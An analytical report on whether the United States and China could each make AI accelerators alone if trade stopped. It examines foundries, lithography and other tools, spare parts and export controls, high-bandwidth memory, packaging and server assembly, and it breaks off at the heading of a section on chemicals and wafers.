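Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds supply. In September 2026, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad for that reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That claim must start from a far lower estimate of Huawei's production than Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents, because a hundredfold rise from that figure would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia is making now.

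### Foundries on American soil

TSMC's capacity at processes below 7nm is more than 11 times the 7nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei, according to Goujon and colleagues. Most of TSMC's sub-7nm capacity is in Taiwan.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made chips on a 4nm process since late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC announced that the plant had produced its first wafer of Blackwell dies. TSMC originally planned for the plant to make 20,000 wafers a month. It also plans a second plant, due to start 3nm production in 2027, and a third for 2nm chips by the end of the decade. In 2022, TSMC said the first two plants would eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month.

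Intel started large-scale production in Arizona at the end of 2025 on its 18A process, which is roughly 2nm class. It mainly makes its own PC and server processors there. Samsung has been building a 2nm plant in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips there for Tesla. Like SMIC, all three companies print chips with imported lithography machines.

TSMC's first plant could meet about 70% of America's need for Nvidia chips if it made only B200 dies. At its planned 20,000 wafers a month and 50 H100-equivalents a wafer, it would provide about 12 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents. The United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, and if it takes the same share of Nvidia's new chips, it needs about 17 million H100-equivalents.

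This is surprisingly high for a plant with a small fraction of TSMC's capacity, and more than all of SMIC's advanced lines could provide. At 13 H100-equivalents per wafer, SemiAnalysis' figure of 60,000 wafers a month would give China about 9 million H100-equivalents a year if every wafer went to the Ascend 950.

In practice Apple, AMD and others also want the Arizona plant's wafers. If Nvidia got a quarter of them, coverage would fall to about 17%, and it would fall further if the need included the accelerators that Google and Amazon design. In an emergency the US government could direct the wafers to accelerators, much as China's could. But the 4nm plant can't make Nvidia's current Rubin design, which uses a 3nm process, so Nvidia would have to go back to Blackwell until the second plant opened. Moving a design to Intel would be slower still, because every foundry has its own design rules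 and adapting a large processor to new ones usually takes more than a year.

Demand for processors is also growing faster than the plants' capacity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028. At 50 H100-equivalents per wafer, the two Arizona plants would provide 30 million, or about 40% of an American need of 75 million. Newer designs will get more from each wafer, so the true share could be quite a bit higher. Even then, the United States would still depend on Taiwan for a large part of its processors, at a rate of growth well short of a growth explosion lasting many years.

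### Huawei's roadmap and the power its chips need

Huawei sped up its plans in September 2026. It now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than before, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026) reports that the 960PR will also be twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as expected.

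In Epoch AI's main forecast, which predates these changes, Nvidia's lead per chip grows from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Huawei now says that a cluster of 15,488 of its next accelerators will reach 120 exaflops, or about 7.7 petaflops each. If that figure refers to 4-bit arithmetic, as seems likely, the new chip would be nearly four times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Rubin's lead would be closer to 4.5 times.

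That would be an improvement, but it would not necessarily give China more computing power in total. SMIC uses the same N+3 process for the 960 as for the 950, so much of the extra speed must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a chip with four times the silicon takes four times the wafers. Better circuit design would help without using more wafers, but it is unlikely to provide a fourfold gain alone. After the new roadmap came out, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 1/25 of Nvidia's.

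Huawei also compensates for its weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, and the company plans systems with thousands. Linking the chips lets them work together on a large model, but it does not reduce the silicon or electricity each calculation takes.

The effect shows in finished data centres. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill them. They estimated that the site operates about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Huawei had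 sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which together would provide only about three-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so Horinger needs about 40% more power than Nvidia hardware from 2022 for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's more recent GB200 system for the same work, according to the SemiAnalysis figures that Goujon and colleagues use.

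Goujon and colleagues assume that this ratio will roughly hold until 2030, but it could well rise. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, and Huawei would need a similar gain to keep the ratio where it is. If Huawei made no progress, the ratio would rise above 13. Huawei will surely make some progress, but SMIC's process will change little before 2028, and denser processes are one of the main ways to save power.

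For now China can afford the extra electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* points out that power in some Chinese regions cost $56 a megawatt-hour in 2025, while the average in 2022 was above $90, and that Chinese buyers couldn't get Nvidia's system anyway. The inefficiency would matter more in a growth explosion, because each doubling of China's computing power would require at least two and a half times as many new generators, transformers and cooling units as the same doubling with Nvidia's hardware.

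### Legacy chips

Older chips make up nearly 90% of the chips sold worldwide. They control power, read sensors and drive motors. A humanoid robot may contain about a thousand of them, so a million robots would need about a billion.

China is much stronger in legacy chips than in advanced processors. Its plants made 40% of the world's legacy chips in 2025, up from 32% in 2023 and about 17% in 2015, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have half of world capacity by the end of the decade. Chinese firms are investing most heavily at 28nm, a cheap and durable process for car and factory electronics. DUV machines can print 28nm chips without the long series of passes that 7nm requires.

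China's factories also use a very large share of these chips, so China may not make enough to meet its own demand. American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese firms still lead in higher-grade chips for cars and industrial machines, some of which would be hard to replace quickly. The United States has substantial producers, such as Texas Instruments, but Goujon and colleagues warn that cheap Chinese chips could drive American and allied firms out of parts of the market. An American robot industry might then get its AI processors from Arizona but have to import the chips that run the motors.

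## Can each country build the machines that make chips?

Neither country can equip an advanced chip plant entirely from its own factories. The United States makes most kinds of chipmaking tools but no advanced lithography scanners. China makes nearly every kind, but most of its tools are less capable than American or Japanese ones. It began producing advanced scanners in 2026, but has made only a handful.

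Chip plants build a chip in layers and repeat roughly the same steps for each layer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a film that may be only a few atoms thick. A coater spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film. A scanner projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and a developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it, usually with a plasma of reactive gas. Inspection tools look for defects, and measuring tools check the width and position of the lines. Other machines clean the wafers, polish them flat or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

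The table lists the main makers of four kinds of tool. The last column shows the share of Chinese plants' 2025 purchases that was made in China, from figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

| Tool | American makers | Other foreign makers | Chinese makers | Chinese share of China's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None at the leading edge | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Aishengna, SMEE | 18% |
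| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, Piotech | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | SiCarrier | 25% |

### What the United States would lack

The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell chipmaking tools to nearly every advanced foundry in the world, including TSMC's and Samsung's, but they make some of them abroad. Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, so the United States makes a smaller share of the world's tools than its companies sell.

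Without Dutch and Japanese suppliers, the United States would lose all its current sources of new scanners for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. It also had 98.7% of the 2024 market for immersion DUV scanners, and Japan's Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Immersion scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

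Some other suppliers would be easier to replace. Tokyo Electron has roughly nine-tenths of the market for coaters and developers, and ASM International, a separate Dutch company, leads in depositing films one layer of atoms at a time. American firms make related equipment and could probably produce passable substitutes for both companies' machines. Japan's Lasertec would be harder to replace, because only its machines use EUV light to check the masks that carry EUV patterns.

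American chip plants could keep using the scanners they already had, but their output would soon stop growing. TSMC's Arizona plant could add American etching and deposition tools, but every wafer would still have to go through a scanner dozens of times. Once the existing scanners were running around the clock, the plant could produce more computing power only through better yields or chip designs, and neither could double it every year for long.

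### Where an EUV machine comes from

Even the Netherlands can't build an EUV machine alone. Each one has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project. To make EUV light, the machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser made by the German company Trumpf hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed this light source.

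The machine needs mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light. The mirrors come from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary in Germany that supplies EUV optics only to ASML. ASML owns 24.9% of the subsidiary. ASML makes large modules for its scanners in Connecticut, in a factory it acquired in 2001 when it bought the last major American scanner maker. It assembles the finished machines in the Netherlands.

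If trade stopped, the United States would keep the California and Connecticut factories, along with a working light source, several other modules and the engineers who make them. It would lack the mirrors, Trumpf's lasers and workers who have assembled a complete EUV machine. The mirrors would probably be the hardest part to replace, because only Zeiss has made them well enough for commercial use.

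Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, are trying other approaches. xLight wants to make EUV light with a large particle accelerator and send it to ASML's scanners. That could make the scanners faster, but the accelerator would replace a part that the United States already makes. Substrate is trying to build its own X-ray lithography systems, which would be far more useful to a country without ASML. AI Futures Project considers Substrate's plan more speculative than xLight's.

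### Chinese tools outside lithography

Foreign firms still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools, according to Goujon and colleagues. But in the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, the five leading foreign firms' sales in China fell by an average of 3% a year, while those of the top five local firms grew by 36% a year. If sales by all foreign and local suppliers changed at these rates, Chinese toolmakers would have half of their home market in a little over three years.

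Tom's Hardware reports a higher local share, 35% of equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. That figure comes from China's semiconductor industry association and may cover a different set of tools. Some of the growth is also compulsory, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Rising sales are therefore weaker evidence of rising quality than they would be in a free market.

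Naura has the widest range of the Chinese toolmakers, covering nearly every step except lithography. In the last quarter of 2025 it overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China. AMEC, founded by engineers from Lam Research and Applied Materials, specialises in etching. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) says that 5nm production lines reportedly use its etching tools, which would put them close to the best American ones. Piotech makes deposition tools. SiCarrier, which has close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025. It had taken more than $1 billion in orders by that September, but tools shown at a trade fair may be years away from reliable use in a factory.

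YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, provides better evidence that local tools work in mass production. Before American restrictions hit it in 2022, it bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers. It now reportedly gets more than half of its tools from Chinese firms, and in early 2026 it had 13% of the world market for its type of memory. YMTC's chips are an unusually favourable case, however. They consist of many stacked films with deep holes etched through them, so they depend more on etching and deposition than on printing very fine lines, while SMIC's processors need both.

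Leaders of China's chip industry are less confident in its toolmakers than sales figures suggest. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a design-software company jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. Three firms developing similar etching tools may each have too few engineers and customers to catch up with Lam Research.

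### China's first immersion scanners

For two decades, China's main lithography company was SMEE, a state-backed firm in Shanghai. Most of the machines it has sold are for packaging chips, which requires much less precision than printing transistors. An immersion scanner it announced in 2023 never went into use. SMIC made its 7nm chips on ASML machines it had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out.

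China then made faster progress. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV scanners (Potkin, 2026). It had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier-affiliated start-up whose prototype SMIC had been testing since 2025. Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first ones going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the company has not confirmed them.

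The chipmakers will spend 2026 testing the machines rather than making large numbers of chips with them, so the word "production" can mislead. The scanners reportedly print 28nm chips in a single exposure and could reach 7nm with multi-patterning. Whether they can do so economically depends largely on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up each pattern with the one below it. ASML's best immersion scanner is accurate to 2.5 nanometres. A simpler scanner that the Chinese government ordered from SMEE in late 2025 has to achieve only 15 nanometres, about half the distance between the closest lines on a 7nm chip. Nobody has published the overlay of Aishengna's machine or how many wafers it can expose per hour.

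Twenty Chinese immersion scanners a year would matter a great deal for AI chip production if they worked well, even though ASML sells about 130 a year. Their quality is at least as important as their number. Suppose a 7nm wafer needs 60 passes through an immersion scanner, and the Chinese machine exposes half as many wafers an hour as ASML's 330 and runs three-quarters of the time. Each scanner could then handle about 1,500 wafers a month, and 20 could handle 30,000, which is half the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026. If the machines were only a tenth as fast as ASML's, 20 of them would add about 6,000 wafers a month.

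Aishengna also depends on Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that many of the critical components are Japanese, while Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* says that most components are Chinese and some critical ones come from Japan. Both may be right, since a scanner has many ordinary parts and a few very difficult ones. Delays at suppliers have already limited output in 2026. If Japan stopped selling the critical parts, Aishengna could finish scanners only until its stock ran out, unless Chinese firms had learned to make those parts by then.

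### An EUV light source is not an EUV scanner

China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the story came out, and none had been reported by September 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

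Much of the prototype consists of foreign parts. Its builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to copy them. People in the project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

Other Chinese groups have built only the light source. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled one that it says has 90% Chinese components. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method. ASML's production machines have about 600 watts. Each exposure with the Langdao source would therefore take about 40 times as long, which is far too slow for a commercial plant.

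More power would solve only part of the problem, because most of the light never reaches the wafer. In ASML's machines it bounces off about 11 surfaces, including the mask, and each reflects at most about 70% of it. The share that arrives is

0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. If each surface reflected only 65%, less than 1% would arrive, and the machine would need more than twice the power to work at the same speed. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth, since a bump much smaller than a nanometre can blur the pattern. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* describes the mirrors as one of the prototype's biggest hurdles.

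A complete scanner must also move the mask and wafer at high speed while keeping them aligned to within a nanometre or two, thousands of times a day, without breaking down. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho compares China's progress with that of the South Korean firm Esol. Esol has also generated EUV light and printed a pattern with it, but its equipment is for inspection, and nobody expects it to compete with ASML. ASML needed at least 12 years to get from demonstration machines to commercial 5nm production. The Shenzhen prototype is evidence that China has assembled many of the right parts and people, but it doesn't yet increase the number of chips China can make.

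### Spare parts and servicing

A chip plant still depends on the toolmaker after it buys a machine. The laser chambers in DUV scanners wear out, tin gradually dirties the mirrors in EUV light sources, and plasma erodes the inside of etching tools. The toolmaker's engineers replace these parts, recalibrate the machine and update its software. Goujon and colleagues warn that without such services, China's foreign tools would degrade and eventually fail.

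Chinese chip plants have prepared for this by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. They can also take some machines apart to keep others running, though this leaves them with fewer. China imported about 180 DUV scanners between 2021 and 2024, so it has plenty to take apart. But if they all wore out, Aishengna would need nine years to replace them at 20 a year, and China's capacity wouldn't grow in that time.

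A bill in the US Congress would cut off some of this support. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would stop sales of immersion DUV scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which Washington could apply its own rules to their companies. The original bill would also have banned servicing machines these chipmakers already had. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), negotiators have since softened the servicing ban, so that ASML and others would instead need American permission to service restricted tools.

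On 5 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in objecting to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said allies must agree on such controls rather than have them imposed.

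The softer version could still have a large effect, depending on how many permits Washington granted. If it refused nearly all of them, SMIC would have trouble keeping its 7nm lines running, let alone expanding them. But refusal would also give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to use Aishengna's machines. Until now they have mostly avoided Chinese scanners because ASML's print more wafers with fewer defects, so Chinese lithography engineers have had little chance to test their machines in real production and fix the faults. AI Futures Project considers such testing essential, and sees wider use of Chinese scanners in chip plants as a better sign of progress than any announcement of a new prototype.

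A complete halt in trade would cause the same problem in Arizona. The United States would be better prepared than China, because ASML employs thousands of people in the United States and makes light sources and other modules there. American engineers could keep many scanners running for quite some time, but they could not get new mirrors from Germany or parts that ASML makes only in the Netherlands. Eventually they too would have to take parts from some machines to repair others.

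### Building the tools without imported parts

Etching and deposition tools are much simpler than scanners, but they also have international supply chains. They need vacuum pumps, valves, gas controllers, ceramic parts and power supplies that keep the plasma steady. American companies such as MKS and Advanced Energy make many of these parts, while Japanese firms are strong in valves and ceramics, and Britain-based Edwards is a leading maker of vacuum pumps. American firms make at least some of nearly every component, so American toolmakers could probably redesign their machines around domestic parts. They would have to test the new versions, because a slightly different valve or ceramic can contaminate wafers, and they would lose production during the testing.

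China's toolmakers have had more practice at coping with restricted supplies of parts. In December 2024 the United States added Naura, Piotech, SiCarrier and many other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts sales of American parts to them. The leading Chinese toolmakers kept growing rapidly, so they must have found other suppliers, used stockpiled parts or obtained American parts indirectly. Their growth doesn't show that they could also manage without Japanese and European parts, and Aishengna's scanners suggest that they couldn't for the most difficult machines.

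A single part with no Chinese maker would stop Langdao from building more light sources, even though its light source may well be 90% Chinese. American tools are similarly vulnerable. Goujon and colleagues expect that China could answer the MATCH Act by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or the rare-earth magnets used in chipmaking equipment.

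## Can each country make its own AI memory and assemble finished accelerators?

If trade stopped today, the United States could make processor dies in Arizona but no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. China has started making HBM but has to discard most of it. Both countries can package accelerators and build servers on at least a modest scale, so memory would limit how many accelerators each could finish.

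### Why accelerators need stacked memory

A processor running an AI model has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for every token it writes. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so it could write at most 80 tokens a second for one user. A processor reading ordinary server memory at half a terabyte a second could write only five. Serving many users at once increases total output, because the processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them, but the processor then needs extra memory to keep track of every conversation.

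HBM is made from DRAM, the same basic kind of chip used for a computer's ordinary working memory. It is faster mainly because it has more connections. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines running across a circuit board, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in the B200, has 1,024, each only a few millimetres long.

To build a stack, the manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It grinds the dies thinner than a human hair, then bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die that directs the traffic. One bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each die bonds correctly with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability

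Y = pⁿ.

In a stack of twelve dies, a 97% success rate per die gives a yield of 69%, while 89% gives only 25%. Those are close to the yields reported in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which are around 70% for South Korea's SK Hynix and 20–30% for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Fairly small differences at each step would be enough to explain the gap. Bonding probably doesn't cause all of CXMT's losses, though, since some stacks may fail because their dies are faulty or too slow.

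HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity. Micron, the only large American memory maker, has said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory of the same capacity. A B200 contains 64 memory dies. If each measures about 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds roughly 530, and at a 70% yield it provides the memory for nearly six B200s. A wafer of processor dies is enough for about 20 B200s. If TSMC's first Arizona plant made only B200 dies at its planned 20,000 wafers a month, its output would therefore need about 70,000 wafers of HBM a month.

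### Where Micron makes its memory

SK Hynix and Samsung control about 85% of the HBM market and Micron has the other 15%, according to Goujon and colleagues. More recent Counterpoint Research figures, cited by Reuters, put SK Hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%.

The American share of HBM production is probably zero if counted by where the plants are. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Micron designed its HBM in the United States, fabricated it in Japan, and packaged and tested it in Taiwan. Micron planned to open an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in 2026 and to add a lot of capacity from 2027, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. In July 2026 it also broke ground on a $9.3 billion expansion of its Hiroshima plant. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Japanese government is paying about half the cost and that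 shipments should begin around summer 2028.

Micron has larger plans for the United States, but most of them are for later years. In July 2026, it raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 (Micron 2026).

| Micron plant | First wafers | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Manassas, Virginia | Already producing | DDR4 for cars, medical devices, industry and defence |
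| Boise, Idaho, first new plant | Mid-2027 | Leading-edge DRAM, including dies for HBM |
| Boise, Idaho, second new plant | Late 2028 | Leading-edge DRAM, including dies for HBM |
| Clay, New York, first plant | About 2030 | Leading-edge DRAM |

The New York date comes from slides that Micron (2026) prepared for the surrounding county. At all these plants, the first wafer only starts a ramp-up that usually lasts a year or more.

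Micron will also need a plant to stack its Idaho dies. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Micron would add HBM stacking to its Virginia plant. But TrendForce reports a later plan to bring HBM packaging to the United States after Micron completes its second Idaho plant. Micron therefore probably won't supply much American HBM before 2029. SK Hynix might provide a faster route, because it plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028. That plant is meant to stack dies from South Korea. If those dies stopped coming, its engineers could try to adapt the process to Micron's Idaho dies.

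Even if Micron met its long-term goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States, the country would still make far less HBM than it needs. If the same proportion applied to HBM and Micron kept 18% of the market, American plants would make about 7% of the world's supply. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so this would cover only about a tenth of its need. The government could raise that figure by ordering Micron to make HBM instead of ordinary DRAM, but then computers, cars and robots would run short of memory.

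The United States and its allies together do not have this problem, because nearly all of the three companies' HBM plants are in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. Of these, only Singapore is outside the G7+.

### China's progress in memory

China is much stronger in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. CXMT's share of the world's DRAM capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024, and Goujon and colleagues judge its products to be two to three years behind the best. Ma reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026. Its share of revenue was lower than its share of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, at 10% according to Reuters and 7% according to The Investor, though both cite Counterpoint. Either figure suggests that CXMT's memory is worth less per wafer than its competitors' memory.

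CXMT's share also excludes the plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, where South Korea's SK Hynix has made more than a third of its DRAM in recent years. If trade stopped, Beijing could keep that plant's output in China, at least until the plant ran out of foreign parts and expertise. China would still probably be short of ordinary DRAM, because its factories assemble most of the world's phones and laptops.

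CXMT aimed to mass-produce HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in 2026, but it seems to have missed that target. In April, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* cited South Korean press reports of a delay. The Investor reported that by September CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E for two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, to test. At the end of October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, though one of its sources said that in testing the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. SK Hynix has been mass-producing HBM3E since 2024 and has moved on to HBM4.

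CXMT's decision to go ahead despite such poor yields shows how badly China needs the memory. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms that buy it through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price.

CXMT's planned HBM capacity could supply memory for roughly 1.5 million accelerators a year at a 25% yield, or 4.2 million at SK Hynix's yield. The Borecraft blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 of its roughly 300,000 wafers a month to HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, which would take 64 dies of the size SK Hynix used for HBM3. With 530 dies on a wafer and a 25% yield, each wafer would supply memory for about two accelerators.

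Rhodium estimated that China would make enough processor dies in 2027 for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Ascend chips. Unless CXMT improves its yield, a shortage of memory would keep China near the bottom of that range even after CXMT had converted all 60,000 wafers. CXMT is still far below that volume, so most of the Ascend chips that Huawei is finishing in 2026 must use memory that was stockpiled, smuggled or made at another Chinese plant.

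Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 series uses memory of the company's own design instead of standard HBM3. The 950PR reads only 1.6 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei intends it for processing prompts, which depends more on computing power than memory speed. The 950DT, intended for generating answers, reads 4 terabytes a second. For a model with 100 gigabytes of weights, the two chips could generate at most 16 and 40 tokens a second for one user, compared with 80 for the B200. Using slower memory for prompt processing is a sensible way to stretch a limited supply, but Huawei's memory still requires a manufacturer to make the DRAM dies.

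Lack of EUV is a smaller obstacle in memory than in processors. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that Micron used only DUV machines through its "1β" generation of DRAM, and needed EUV for just one layer of the next, 1γ. It expects CXMT to be able to reach 1β with DUV alone, but to find later generations extremely difficult. Micron builds its HBM4 from 1β dies, so in principle CXMT could make the newest type of HBM now on sale without EUV. CXMT's dependence on foreign DUV scanners and other tools, which the MATCH Act targets, is a more immediate problem. Naura and two smaller Chinese firms are developing their own stacking tools.

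YMTC, the storage-chip maker that gets over half its tools from Chinese suppliers, may become a second source. Borecraft reports that about half the capacity of YMTC's new plant is for DRAM and that the company is working on HBM. YMTC has never made DRAM in volume, but it already builds its storage chips by bonding a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, and HBM makers expect to use a similar kind of bonding in future stacks.

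### Joining the processor and memory

An HBM stack has too many data lines for an ordinary circuit board, so the packaging plant mounts the stacks and processor dies side by side on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring. The plant solders them to it with thousands of microscopic bumps and fills the gaps with resin. It then attaches the interposer to a substrate, a small, densely wired circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can warp and crack its solder joints.

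Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this work at about 90%. That figure includes TSMC's plants in every country, but almost all of them are in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share must be similar. Even the first Blackwell dies made at TSMC's Arizona plant had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

New plants should eventually remove this detour. TSMC announced two packaging plants for Arizona in March 2025. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on its own Arizona plant in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in 2024, but it joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of TSMC's interposers, so Nvidia would have to redesign and retest its packages before Intel could assemble them. The United States could probably package a useful number of accelerators within a year or two of a trade halt, well before it could supply them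 with American-made HBM.

China has more packaging experience. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are among the largest packaging companies in the world, and Tongfu packages many of AMD's processors. Most of their work is simpler than packaging AI accelerators, but Chinese plants also package Huawei's chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so China must be able to package at least that many accelerators a year. Interposers don't need advanced lithography because a 65nm process is good enough for their wiring, and Chinese foundries have long had more advanced processes than that. Packaging could still limit output if China solved its memory problem, because the plants would then have to handle several times as many chips.

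### Boards and servers

Server assembly is the easiest step to move. Workers mount the accelerators on boards, add ordinary processors, network chips, power supplies and cooling, and test the result. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most of the servers that American companies use, many of them in Taiwan and Mexico. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build its AI servers in Houston and Wistron would build them near Dallas. A server factory takes a year or two to set up, compared with four or more years for a memory plant.

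The United States is much weaker at making server parts. It makes only about 4% of the world's printed circuit boards, while China makes more than half. American board makers mostly serve defence and other specialised customers, and they would have to expand many times over. Servers also need flash memory for storage, but Micron makes its flash in Singapore, and SanDisk, the other big American supplier, gets its from plants in Japan. China has its own flash maker, YMTC, plenty of circuit boards and several large server makers, including Inspur and Lenovo, so it could build far more servers than it could fill with accelerators.

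### The step that limits each country

| Step | United States alone | China alone |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Enough for 4.8 million B200s a year, if TSMC's first Arizona plant makes nothing else | Enough for 1.2 million to over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027 |
| HBM | None until about 2029 | Enough for about 1.5 million Ascend chips a year at CXMT's planned capacity and current yield |
| Advanced packaging | Intel's plant now, others from about 2028 | At least 800,000 accelerators a year |
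| Servers | New factories in Texas, but few circuit boards or storage chips | More than enough |

The American limit of zero applies only to accelerators that use HBM. Designers can instead store a model's weights inside the processors, as the American company Groq did with its first chip. GlobalFoundries made that chip on a 14nm process that it runs in New York. The chip is very fast, but it holds only 230 megabytes, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take more than 400 chips. Without HBM, the United States might accept that for its most urgent work. It could also attach ordinary DRAM from Virginia to Nvidia's processors, but answers would be much slower.

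If trade stopped in 2026, China would probably make more new accelerators than the United States for the next two or three years, but it would not quickly close the gap in total computing power. Huawei's expected output for 2026 provides about as much computing power as Nvidia produces in two weeks. At that rate, China would need almost 20 years to match what the United States is likely to install in 2026. Raising CXMT's yield to 70% would cut this to about seven years if the other production steps kept up, and going faster would require more memory plants.

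## Where do the chemicals, gases and wafers for chipmaking come from?

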